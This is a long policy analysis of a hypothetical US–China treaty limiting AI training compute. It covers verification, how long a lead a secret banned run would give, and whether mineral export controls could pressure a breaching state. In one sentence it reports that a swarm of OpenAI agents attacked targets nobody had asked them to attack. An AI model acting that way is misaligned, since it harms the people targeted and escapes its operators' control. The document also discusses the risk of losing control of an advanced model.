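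Progress in training methods would also reduce the number of chips needed for the compute reserve. A lagging state might need only a few thousand extra chips to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today. But the leading state could use the same improvements to train a much better model, so the smaller reserve would help only if the two sides cared more about whether a model reached a particular level of danger than about who was ahead.

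If the draft treaty's restrictions on research failed to slow this decline, the treaty would need a lower ceiling every year. Either country could break it from smaller and smaller hidden sites, so the United States would have as much reason to worry as China.

### Objections to signing

Some American critics think an agreement would mostly help China. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), Dodge and Hochberg argue that Beijing wants limits because it is behind and intends to cheat. They think American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They call meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime" and want the United States to deny China chips, chip-making tools and skilled workers instead.

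The prediction that China would cheat is based on China's record on trade agreements and on German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. This evidence is suggestive but doesn't show what China would do about AI. The argument about verification is strongest for hidden sites and for the use of finished models, where the same model can draft a contract or help a hacker. A training limit would be easier to verify because it depends on how much computing a facility has done, which Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could determine at facilities they monitor. The United States could also answer Chinese cheating in kind.

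One of Dodge and Hochberg's examples supports settling penalties in advance. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles, but they lacked the political will to enforce it. An automatic penalty would not create that will, but it would spare governments from negotiating a response after each violation.

Chinese commentators have the opposite suspicion. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes several who see American talk of a slowdown as a way to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, says of American companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Ma and the others were responding to calls from the heads of AI companies, not to a draft treaty binding both countries. But a Chinese government that shared their view would want strong protection against an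 American breach before signing anything.

The Townhall opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) records a similar reaction in Beijing. When its author mentioned American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear weapons, a Chinese counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Goldstein and Salib's claim that China will not accept permanent second place points to the same difficulty. An enforcement clause could protect China from cheating, but China would remain behind if both sides obeyed a treaty that preserved the existing gap.

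Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development while keeping the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators continuous access to their work, companies in democracies would agree on common limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Amodei says the United States need not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown. Qi reports that he also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would preserve or widen the compute gap. Anthropic has likewise urged democracies not to make it easier for China to catch up, an objection that applies directly to chip transfers and a compute reserve.

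Amodei's evaluators could be a model for inspectors who watch a run from inside, though a Chinese official in an American laboratory would raise far greater fears of spying than an American evaluator. His plan also leaves the two governments' aims in conflict. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If China expected this, it would have more reason to demand a key to American chips, and the United States would have more reason to refuse.

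Officials on both sides have stated other conditions. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". It also describes a China Central Television post that many observers took as a signal of China's terms for talks. The post called for a distinction between real security threats and ordinary technological competition, and for the United States to show that any rules applied to its own companies. A penalty that China could impose itself would partly meet the demand about American companies.

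### What the leading state would gain

A leading state might give its rival a means of enforcement because the rival would not sign otherwise, or because it would rather lose a licence than have someone attack a data centre. If Chinese-made chips carried the same locks, the United States would have this power too, and could stop a Chinese training run without first finding every hidden site.

The earlier example of preventive war gives a rough idea of how much this could be worth. A war would leave the leading state with 50 of the 100 that the two states share each period. A deal would leave it with 69, but the lagging state could not trust the leading state to keep the deal. If a shared key made the promise believable, the leading state would be 19 per period better off than in a war.

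The leading state would do better still if it built the model and the lagging state did nothing, since it would get 95 per period once the model was ready. Ignoring the time before then, the leading state should prefer the deal only if it puts the chance of war above about 58%. Few analysts think war is that likely, so the fear of war alone would probably not persuade it. Daley reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring. A leading state that expects a decisive and lasting advantage has little reason to join, while one that is unsure how long its lead will last may value a warning about its rival.

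The deal is more attractive to the leading state if it also fears its own AI. Suppose it sees a one-in-four chance of losing control of the new model and, with it, everything it hoped to gain. The expected benefit of building then falls from 95 to about 71, and the deal becomes attractive once the chance of war exceeds about 11%. Amodei wrote his essay after a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and he warned that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. A government that shared his concern would give up less by handing its rival a key. It would also give up less if it doubted that its lead would last, because the figure of 95 assumes the lagging state never catches up.

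## How lasting a lead a breach would give

The lagging state has little need to respond quickly, or at all, if the lead from a breach fades within months, but it has a strong motive for preventive action if the lead keeps growing. Evidence from benchmark scores, company disclosures and an outside investigation of one American laboratory supports both possibilities.

People disagree partly because they use the word "lead" for three different gaps. One state may have a better model than the other, may improve its models faster, or may be able to run more AI systems at once. The United States is ahead of China in all three, but by very different amounts.

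### The gap in model quality

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, the world's best model has been American since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the lag at six to nine months in November 2026. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, put it at only two to three months in the spring, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14.

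Raw scores make the two countries look closer. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. But scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, so the percentage gap can shrink while the lag in months stays the same.

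Converting scores into months is also difficult, because companies release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely score the same. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 describes three methods. The first two compare a Chinese model with the American model scoring just above or just below it, and so over- or underestimate the lag. The third, which scaling01 prefers, fits smooth lines to both countries' scores and measures the distance between them.

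The estimated length of a lead can depend heavily on how it is measured. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points on its index. But Epoch AI also found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months.

These comparisons mostly cover models that outsiders can test. AI companies also have stronger models that they use only internally, and a government that broke a training limit would probably keep its model secret too.

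### Catching up by copying

Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can save much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes what American companies disclosed in February 2026. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

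When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. Analysts disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, called it part of the reason. The Brookings Institution has also said it may partly explain how Chinese laboratories approach American performance with far less compute.

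*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, goes further and suggests that the American lead might be far larger without distillation. It argues that Chinese developers have stayed a few months behind too consistently to be inventing independently, and that copying each new American model would produce such a steady lag. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, since researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and laboratories everywhere distil one another's models. Just Security, which wants sanctions on the Chinese companies, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model.

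Distillation would be much less useful after a secret breach, because it requires the stronger model's answers, and a government hiding a banned model would not sell access to it. The seven-month lag comes from a market where American companies sell access to most of their best models, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly China could match a model the United States kept to itself.

Stealing the weights, the parameters that make up the finished model, requires no such access. Parrack warns that American laboratories are not on track to protect their weights against a foreign government, and calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy the models or the methods behind them.

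A lagging state could also wait for better training methods. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a state that stayed under the 10^24 FLOP ceiling would need just over four years to match today's 10^26 FLOP model. A state that abandoned the ceiling could catch up sooner. With today's methods, China's Horinger site would need about three and a half years to match Colossus 2's largest 90-day run. If China waited a year for better methods, it could then train an equally capable model there in 14 months, or 26 months in total. But China would have to discover or copy those methods, and the United States could use them for its next model.

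### Why 3.5 times the compute gives 1.9 times the speed

Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes a laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast, assuming both sides have equally good models. Extra compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. But some experiments cannot be designed until others have finished. A laboratory also tends to try its most promising ideas first, so the additional experiments are less likely to succeed.

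The estimate is close to the square root of 3.5, which is 1.87. Under a square-root rule, doubling the speed of research takes four times the compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same rule in a simple model where the labour of researchers and the compute for experiments matter equally:

research speed ∝ √labour × √experiment compute

With the same researchers and 3.5 times the experiment compute, research goes about 1.9 times as fast. If the extra compute also ran enough AI researchers to supply 3.5 times as much useful labour, research would go 3.5 times as fast. In practice the gain would be smaller because, as Cotra notes, a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person. Still, extra compute should speed up research more as AI takes over more of the work, as Parrack expects.

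The historical record doesn't show a difference in speed this large. If Chinese laboratories had worked at 1/1.9 of the American speed for three years without copying anything, they would have fallen about 17 months further behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag over roughly that period at only seven months. Chinese developers may have copied enough to make up the difference, in which case a well-guarded banned model could open a much longer lead. The compute gap between laboratories may also have been smaller then, or compute may matter less than Parrack thinks.

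Anthropic favours the first explanation. It thinks distillation and loopholes in export controls have kept China close, and that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by ending both. The American think tank CNAS (2025) also expected compute to produce a self-reinforcing advantage and the gap in AI capability to widen. The estimates from 2026 don't clearly show that it has.

### What a copied model does not provide

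Suppose the lagging state steals the banned model on day 90, as soon as it is finished. The two states now have equally good models. But if the leading state has nine times the compute, it can run nine times as many copies, and by the square-root rule it can do research three times as fast.

The lagging state does research at a third of its rival's speed. Six months after the theft, it has made only as much progress as its rival made in the first two months, so it is four months behind. After a year without another theft, it would be eight months behind. If it stole a new model every six months, it would never be more than four months behind in model quality, even though the large compute gap would remain.

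| Gap | Rough American advantage | If China copies the best American model |
|---|---|---|
| Model quality | Several months | Closes until the next American model |
| Research speed | 1.9 times between leading laboratories | Narrows but stays open |
| Number of AI systems | 9 times between countries | Does not change |

A better model is also a better research assistant, so it speeds up research somewhat, but it doesn't remove the advantage of having more compute. Parrack therefore describes the American lead as a few months in research and several years in compute. He suggests that with nine times as many AI workers, the United States could assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker and still have more left for everything else.

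A government also has to put those systems to use. Graylin says that certifying a model for classified American military work can take more than 12 months, while Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. If so, China could catch up in model quality before the American armed forces started using the banned model. The delay gives a lagging state some reassurance about conventional weapons, but less about AI research, because a laboratory can use a new model the day training ends.

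### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest evidence for a growing lead comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

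They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. They also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. The acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said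 that the redactions removed information that could help other AI developers, which suggests that know-how can spread if a laboratory fails to guard it.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explains why doubling the pace of progress would take more than twice the research labour. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If the two had contributed equally and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Research labour is only one input to better methods, so by the square-root rule it would have to be four to nine times as large, the square of that range.

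Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates a factor of ten. Anthropic employees informally report a factor of about twelve. If each better model speeds up work on the next, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A lagging state would fear that kind of lead most, though the extrapolation assumes that no serious bottleneck appears.

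Public models give less support to this view. Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that public releases alone could reflect a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

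IFP, an American think tank, reported in August that Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in one open-ended AI safety project, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23%. But IFP also considers it possible that fully automated research would only maintain the current rate of progress, because data could run short or gains on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work.

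Faster research would make each month of lag matter more. If both countries made progress twice as fast, a seven-month lag would represent as much progress as a 14-month lag did before. The lag in months would not necessarily grow, because China can use AI in its laboratories too.

### What the lagging state would need to know on day 60

The lagging state has discovered the banned run 30 days before it finishes. It can most easily estimate the size of the run, from the number of chips and the power they use. If the run is 10^26 FLOP, China could match it quickly with a site like Horinger. If the run is much larger, the lagging state needs to know whether it could steal the model and whether the leading state plans to sell access.

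It also needs to know what the leading state will do with the model after day 90. Using it mainly to serve customers would add little to the lead in model quality, but using it to design a successor could add a great deal. This may depend on orders the leading state has not yet given.

The effect on research speed is the hardest to judge. In the earlier example with a 9-to-1 gap, the lagging state matched the banned model on day 330, eight months after its rival. The table uses METR's range of estimates to illustrate how much research the leading state could do with the banned model in those eight months.

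| Speed of research with the banned model | Progress by day 330, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 9 |
| 1.4 times | 11 |
| 2 times | 16 |
| 2.9 times | 23 |

At the low end, the lagging state is hardly worse off than its chip shortage alone would leave it, and it can probably wait. At the high end, its rival is almost two years further on by the time it matches the banned model, and the real gap would be larger if research kept accelerating. METR could not narrow the range further, even with 11 weeks of access and the company's cooperation. A foreign intelligence service with 30 days and no cooperation would presumably know less, so the lagging state would have to choose its response without knowing whether the lead would fade.

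### Measurements that would settle the point

China's lag over the next year should help show how much distillation matters. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the lag stayed near seven months after American companies had blocked most copying, Chinese developers probably never depended much on copying. If it grew to a year or more, a closely guarded model would look much harder to match. Washington is also restricting chips, so analysts would have to separate the effect of those restrictions from the effect of blocking distillation.

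A controlled experiment could test the claim about compute by giving several teams the same starting model and research problems but different amounts of compute. If Parrack is right, a team with 3.5 times as much compute should make progress about 1.9 times as fast. Repeating the experiment with AI doing more of the research would show whether the advantage grows. Open-weight models allow a cheaper test, because laboratories of very different sizes can download the same model and try to improve it.

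To find out whether AI research is accelerating, outside investigators would need to repeat METR's study at several laboratories, include unreleased models and publish more of the evidence. They would also need better tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A sustained doubling in the growth of Epoch AI's index, from 14 points a year to 28, would be strong public evidence of acceleration, but it might come long after the laboratories had seen the same change in their own models.

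## Whether economic pressure can bring the breaching state back

A state that cannot match a banned training run may still be able to withhold something its rival needs. Since 2024 China has restricted mineral exports in response to American limits on chip sales, and the United States has sometimes made concessions. The WTO allowed Ecuador, Antigua and Brazil to try similar pressure. None of these disputes involved an AI agreement, so they are only indirect evidence of how a government would react after breaking a training limit.

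### Minerals in return for chips

On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its controls on sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. China had no equivalent chips to withhold, so it turned to raw materials. The next day its commerce ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, according to *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Kurtenbach (2024), in *China bans exports to U.S. of key high-tech materials*, reported the ban as a response to the chip limits.

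The United States kept its December chip controls despite the ban, which hurt particular industries much more than the American economy as a whole. After China restricted antimony in September 2024, its shipments fell by 97% and prices rose by 200%, according to *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS thought a full ban might make little further difference because American buyers had already adapted to the shortage. The US Geological Survey (2024) estimated in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions on the U.S. Economy* that a total ban on exports of those two metals would cost the United States $3.4 billion, roughly 0.01% of its annual output. Some material also got through. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico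 had jumped since the ban.

Rare earths gave China more leverage. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets. Chinese customs recorded 46 tonnes of magnet exports to the United States in May, 93% less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week that month because it was short of magnets.

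The two governments agreed to cut tariffs on 12 May, but each soon accused the other of breaking the deal. The United States then restricted sales of chip-design software and aircraft parts to China, and lifted those restrictions after China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences. In July, Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, an AI chip that the US government had effectively barred from China in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly linked that decision to the agreement on rare-earth magnets. This is the clearest sign that pressure over minerals affected American policy on AI chips, although Nvidia had also been lobbying hard for the sales.

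The next round began on 29 September, when the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China replied on 9 October with its broadest controls yet, which covered five more rare earths and foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. China also planned to decide case by case on rare earth exports for the most advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff the following day. On 30 October Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed on a truce.

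| Subject | What the United States did | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspended the September blacklist rule for a year | Suspended the October rare-earth controls and the December 2024 mineral ban for about a year |
| Shipping | Suspended port fees on Chinese ships | Suspended port fees on American ships |
| Tariffs and trade | Halved a 20% tariff linked to the drug fentanyl | Suspended tariffs on American farm goods and promised to buy soybeans |

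The main American concession on technology was to suspend a month-old rule. The chip controls of December 2024, which help maintain the compute gap, stayed in force. Even this small concession is hard to credit to minerals alone, because Trump also wanted soybean sales and both sides wanted lower tariffs.

The dispute spread within a year from chips to minerals, tariffs, aircraft parts and port fees. This was horizontal escalation, but neither side used or threatened force over the dispute. This supports the view that a lagging state can respond outside AI without starting a war, at least when both governments think the stakes are mainly economic.

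### Scarcity during the truce

China kept much of its leverage after October 2025. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), exporters still need case-by-case licences for the seven rare earths that China restricted in April 2025. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that China also never suspended its ban on sales to American military users.

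Yttrium, one of those seven, shows how severe a shortage can become while a truce is in force. Manufacturers use it to protect jet engines and chip-making machines. Wu's Taiwanese news report *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方* (2026) gives a European price of $1,087 a kilogram in September 2026, about 174 times the price at the end of 2024. By 17 November the North American price was about $1,650, against $9 in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). A separate dispute with Japan led China to tighten its controls in January 2026, which caused part of the shortage.

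Wang (2026), in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, describes how this affected American buyers. China shipped about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide to the United States in March 2026 and none in May or June, then resumed some supply in July. One large American company was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it lacked Chinese licences, and the White House raised the matter with Beijing. Chinese magnet exports to the United States have recovered much better. They reached 512 tonnes in August 2026, 13% less than a year before, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026).

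The United States both loosened and tightened its chip restrictions during the shortage. In December 2025 Washington approved sales of a more capable Nvidia chip in return for a share of the revenue, so it had a commercial motive as well as any wish to secure minerals. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that Washington tightened the rules again in November 2026. Further chip restrictions took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Washington did this while yttrium cost 185 times as much in North America as in China, which suggests that scarce minerals did not give China a veto over American chip policy.

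China has responded by making concessions a little at a time. When American officials asked for more rare earths in a call on 6 November, Chinese officials did not answer directly and raised recent American restrictions, according to Wang. Three days later China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It then extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), said China had learned to keep its promises "step by step". The Shenzhen talks produced no tariff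 changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026).

China has also threatened retaliation over AI itself. On 27 July 2026 its commerce ministry responded to reports that American officials might sanction Chinese AI companies for distillation. It promised "all necessary measures" against actions that substantially harmed China's interests, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry did not specify the measures. The same day it protested against a new 12.5% American tariff and reserved the right to respond to further steps. If China had then imposed a new mineral restriction, the United States could not easily have told which complaint it was meant to answer. A lagging state enforcing a training limit would need to tie each penalty explicitly to the breach.

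### Ecuador, Antigua and Brazil

Three WTO cases are a clearer test, because in each one a tribunal had found a violation and set the size of the penalty. All three wronged countries had permission to retaliate in a different field from the one where they were harmed.

| Dispute | Retaliation authorised | Used? | What the winner obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador and the European Communities, over bananas | $201.6 million a year (2000) | No | Better market access in 2001 and a lower tariff under a 2009 deal |
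| Antigua and the United States, over online gambling | $21 million a year (2007 award) | No | No settlement in the following decade |
| Brazil and the United States, over cotton subsidies | About $829 million for 2010 | No | $147.3 million a year from 2010, then $300 million in 2014 |

Most of what Ecuador bought from Europe was machinery and materials for its own industries. It imported too few consumer goods for tariffs on them to make up the full sum, so the arbitrators let it suspend European rights in sound recordings, designs and regional product names for the remainder, but Ecuador never did. In 2001 the Europeans promised to replace their quota system with a simple tariff by 2006, and after more litigation they agreed in 2009 to cut that tariff in stages from €176 to €114 a tonne. Ecuador was not solely responsible for these changes, because the United States had imposed tariffs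 on $191 million of European goods over the same banana rules.

Antigua had even less to withhold. The United States had cut off Americans' access to its gambling websites, and Antigua bought too few American services to hurt the United States by restricting them. Doing so would also have hurt Antigua itself. Antigua asked to suspend $3.4 billion a year in obligations, and the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year, in intellectual property. The WTO gave final authorisation in January 2013. Antigua discussed setting up a website to sell American films and music without paying their owners but never did so, and the United States kept its restrictions.

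Brazil was a large enough market for its threat of retaliation to put pressure on the United States. The arbitrators accepted that tariffs on American machinery and industrial materials would damage Brazilian industry, so they allowed Brazil to retaliate in services and intellectual property as well once the authorised sum exceeded a certain level. On 8 March 2010 Brazil published a list of American goods that would face higher tariffs from 7 April. A week later it proposed measures against intellectual property, which worried American drug and entertainment companies with no interest in cotton. The two governments reached an interim deal on 6 April, one day before the tariffs were due.

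Under that deal the United States mostly paid to continue its subsidies. It financed a fund for Brazilian cotton growers and changed some export credit guarantees, but left the main cotton subsidies in place until Congress revised them in 2014. Money could compensate Brazil because its farmers had lost money. If the leading state paid compensation but kept a banned AI model, the lagging state would still face whatever danger had led it to sign the treaty.

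### What broad studies of sanctions find

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg (2007) examined 204 cases of sanctions between 1914 and 2000. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on two measures: how far the government imposing the sanctions got what it wanted, and how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. By that standard, 34% of the cases succeeded. The rate was 51% when the aim was a modest change of policy and about 30% when it was a major one.

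Robert Pape thought even this estimate was too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five, which puts the success rate across all 115 cases below 5%. He attributed 18 of the others to military force and rejected the rest for reasons such as a lack of evidence that the target had conceded. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a sanction, since Pape excluded ordinary trade disputes, and a dispute over an AI breach could involve both trade and security.

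Both rates leave out many of the threats that worked. If a government gives way when its rival threatens sanctions, the rival doesn't impose them and researchers may never record the case. Daniel Drezner, in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), found that many disputes ended at the threat stage and that these produced larger concessions than disputes that went on to sanctions. Suppose governments threaten sanctions in 100 disputes and the target gives way at once in 40. If sanctions then succeed in 15 of the remaining 60, the success rate for sanctions is 25%, but economic pressure has worked in 55 of the 100 disputes.

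The higher figure is the better guide to whether the threat of sanctions will prevent a breach of a training limit. By day 60 of a banned run, that threat has already failed. The leading state knew its rival might restrict trade and started training anyway, so the lower figure is more relevant. Sanctions are more likely to work if the leading state had expected to keep the run secret or had thought its rival was bluffing, because it might reconsider once it saw a serious response.

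Neither study closely matches a dispute between the United States and China. The country imposing sanctions usually has a much larger economy than its target. China's economy is large enough to hurt the American one, but the United States can hurt China in return.

### Thirty days

Cutting off minerals on day 60 of the banned run wouldn't stop the data centre, which already has its chips, so the pressure has to work by making the government change its mind.

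Real shortages usually take longer than 30 days to do much damage. Large customers often hold stocks, and so do the traders and parts makers who supply them. Ford's stoppage came more than a month after China imposed its April 2025 controls, and even that was unusually early. In November, the Japanese chip maker Kioxia and the aircraft-engine supplier IHI still said their output had not suffered. Wang reports that in February 2026, ten months after the controls began, two North American coating companies told Reuters that a lack of yttrium had forced them to pause some production.

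Governments can react to an announcement before the shortage arrives. The table lists the number of days from each announcement to the first deal. It also shows how far the banned run would have got if the lagging state had announced a similar measure on day 60 and waited equally long for a deal.

| Measure | First deal | Days | State of the banned run |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rare-earth licences, 4 April 2025 | Tariff cuts, 12 May | 38 | Finished eight days earlier |
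| Brazil's tariff list, 8 March 2010 | Interim deal, 6 April | 29 | 99% complete |
| China's wider rare-earth controls, 9 October 2025 | Truce, 30 October | 21 | 90% complete |

These are among the quickest results in the cases above. China's ban of December 2024 never got the United States to withdraw the chip controls that had provoked it. The fast deals also followed long preparation. Brazil had spent more than seven years on its case, and American companies had already experienced one magnet shortage by October 2025. A threat from a state with no such record would probably take longer to work.

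Even a halt after 21 days would leave the leading state with a model trained on ninety times the permitted compute. Economic pressure announced that late is therefore more useful for undoing the breach or discouraging another one than for stopping the run. If inspections had exposed the run on day 5, less than 30% of the training would have been done by a halt 21 days later. Penalties already set in the treaty could save more time.

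The leading state also chooses when to cheat, so it can stockpile minerals for a year before it starts a banned run. The lagging state may mistake this for ordinary caution, because after the shortages of 2025 and 2026, American companies have good commercial reasons to build up stocks whether or not their government plans a breach.

### Leverage that weakens with use

Export restrictions also give buyers a reason to find other suppliers. The US Defense Department has guaranteed MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for its neodymium-praseodymium, which is used in magnets. Without such a guarantee, lenders might fear that China would resume exports and prices would collapse, leaving a new refinery unable to repay its loans. Paul Wong and Jacob White of the investment firm Sprott, cited by ChinaTechNews.com, stress that buyers need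 refineries and magnet factories outside China as well as new mines.

In November 2026 the United States and a group of partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a pact to protect AI supply chains. The South Korean news report *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (Park, 2026) describes it as part of Pax Silica, an American initiative meant to help the partners recover quickly from supply shocks. Park lists nine signatories, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and India, while Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) counts ten. The pact sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The pact does not itself increase the supply of yttrium, but the working groups could make it easier for members to share supplies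 if China cut one of them off.

Replacing China as a supplier of heavy rare earths is slow. Wang cites an estimate that China has about 99% of the world's capacity for separating these elements, which include dysprosium and terbium. The Japanese trading company Sojitz began working with the Australian miner Lynas in 2011 to reduce Japan's dependence on China, but received its first dysprosium and terbium from Lynas's Malaysian plant only in October 2025. Lynas plans to produce yttrium there by 2028. The French company Solvay expects its first shipments of yttrium-bearing material from Brazil in 2028. In the United States, USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in November 2026. China's leverage should therefore outlast a single 90-day run but may be much weaker within a few years.

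In the earlier deterrence example, a steady trade penalty of 1 per period supplied the total loss of 4 that the lagging state's own training could not. Suppose the leading state finds new suppliers quickly enough to reduce the trade penalty by a fifth every period. The total loss from a penalty that starts at *L* is then:

*L* × 0.8/(1 − 0.8 × 0.8)

To reach 4, the penalty has to start at 1.8 instead of 1. The lagging state would have to do nearly twice as much damage at the outset, and it would probably lose more export sales and look more aggressive.

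A lagging state that expects its leverage to fade has a reason to use it early. This is a milder version of the preventive motive for war. If China thought its control of rare earths would matter much less after 2028, it might respond harshly to a small breach in 2027 instead of saving its strongest measure for a large one. But harsh measures would also make buyers look for other suppliers sooner. Short suspensions and selective licences, like those China used in 2026, let it maintain the threat while selling enough to discourage some buyers from leaving. Judging by yttrium prices, though, China has already given buyers plenty of reason to invest elsewhere.

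### Evidence that would settle the point

The current truce expires on 10 January 2027. If China then restored its October 2025 mineral controls and the United States withdrew its November 2026 chip rules while tariffs stayed the same, that would be much better evidence that restricting minerals can change American AI policy. If tariffs and farm purchases also changed, as they did in 2025, the result would be almost as hard to interpret as it was then.

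Researchers could use existing records to learn more about how quickly economic pressure works. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a database of 1,412 cases that includes threats as well as sanctions. Researchers could count how many ended in a concession within 30 days, and how many of those involved economies of similar size. This would give a better starting estimate than the handful of cases here, though it would miss some successes because some threats are private.

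Governments could also survey how many weeks of yttrium, gallium and magnets their companies hold, and which factories would stop first. Japan keeps the size of its official reserves secret, and other governments may do the same, because a rival that knew the size could work out how long it had to wait. None of this would show how much the leading state valued the banned model. A government might give up a month-old blacklist rule to keep its car factories running and still refuse to delete an AI it expected to decide the balance of power.

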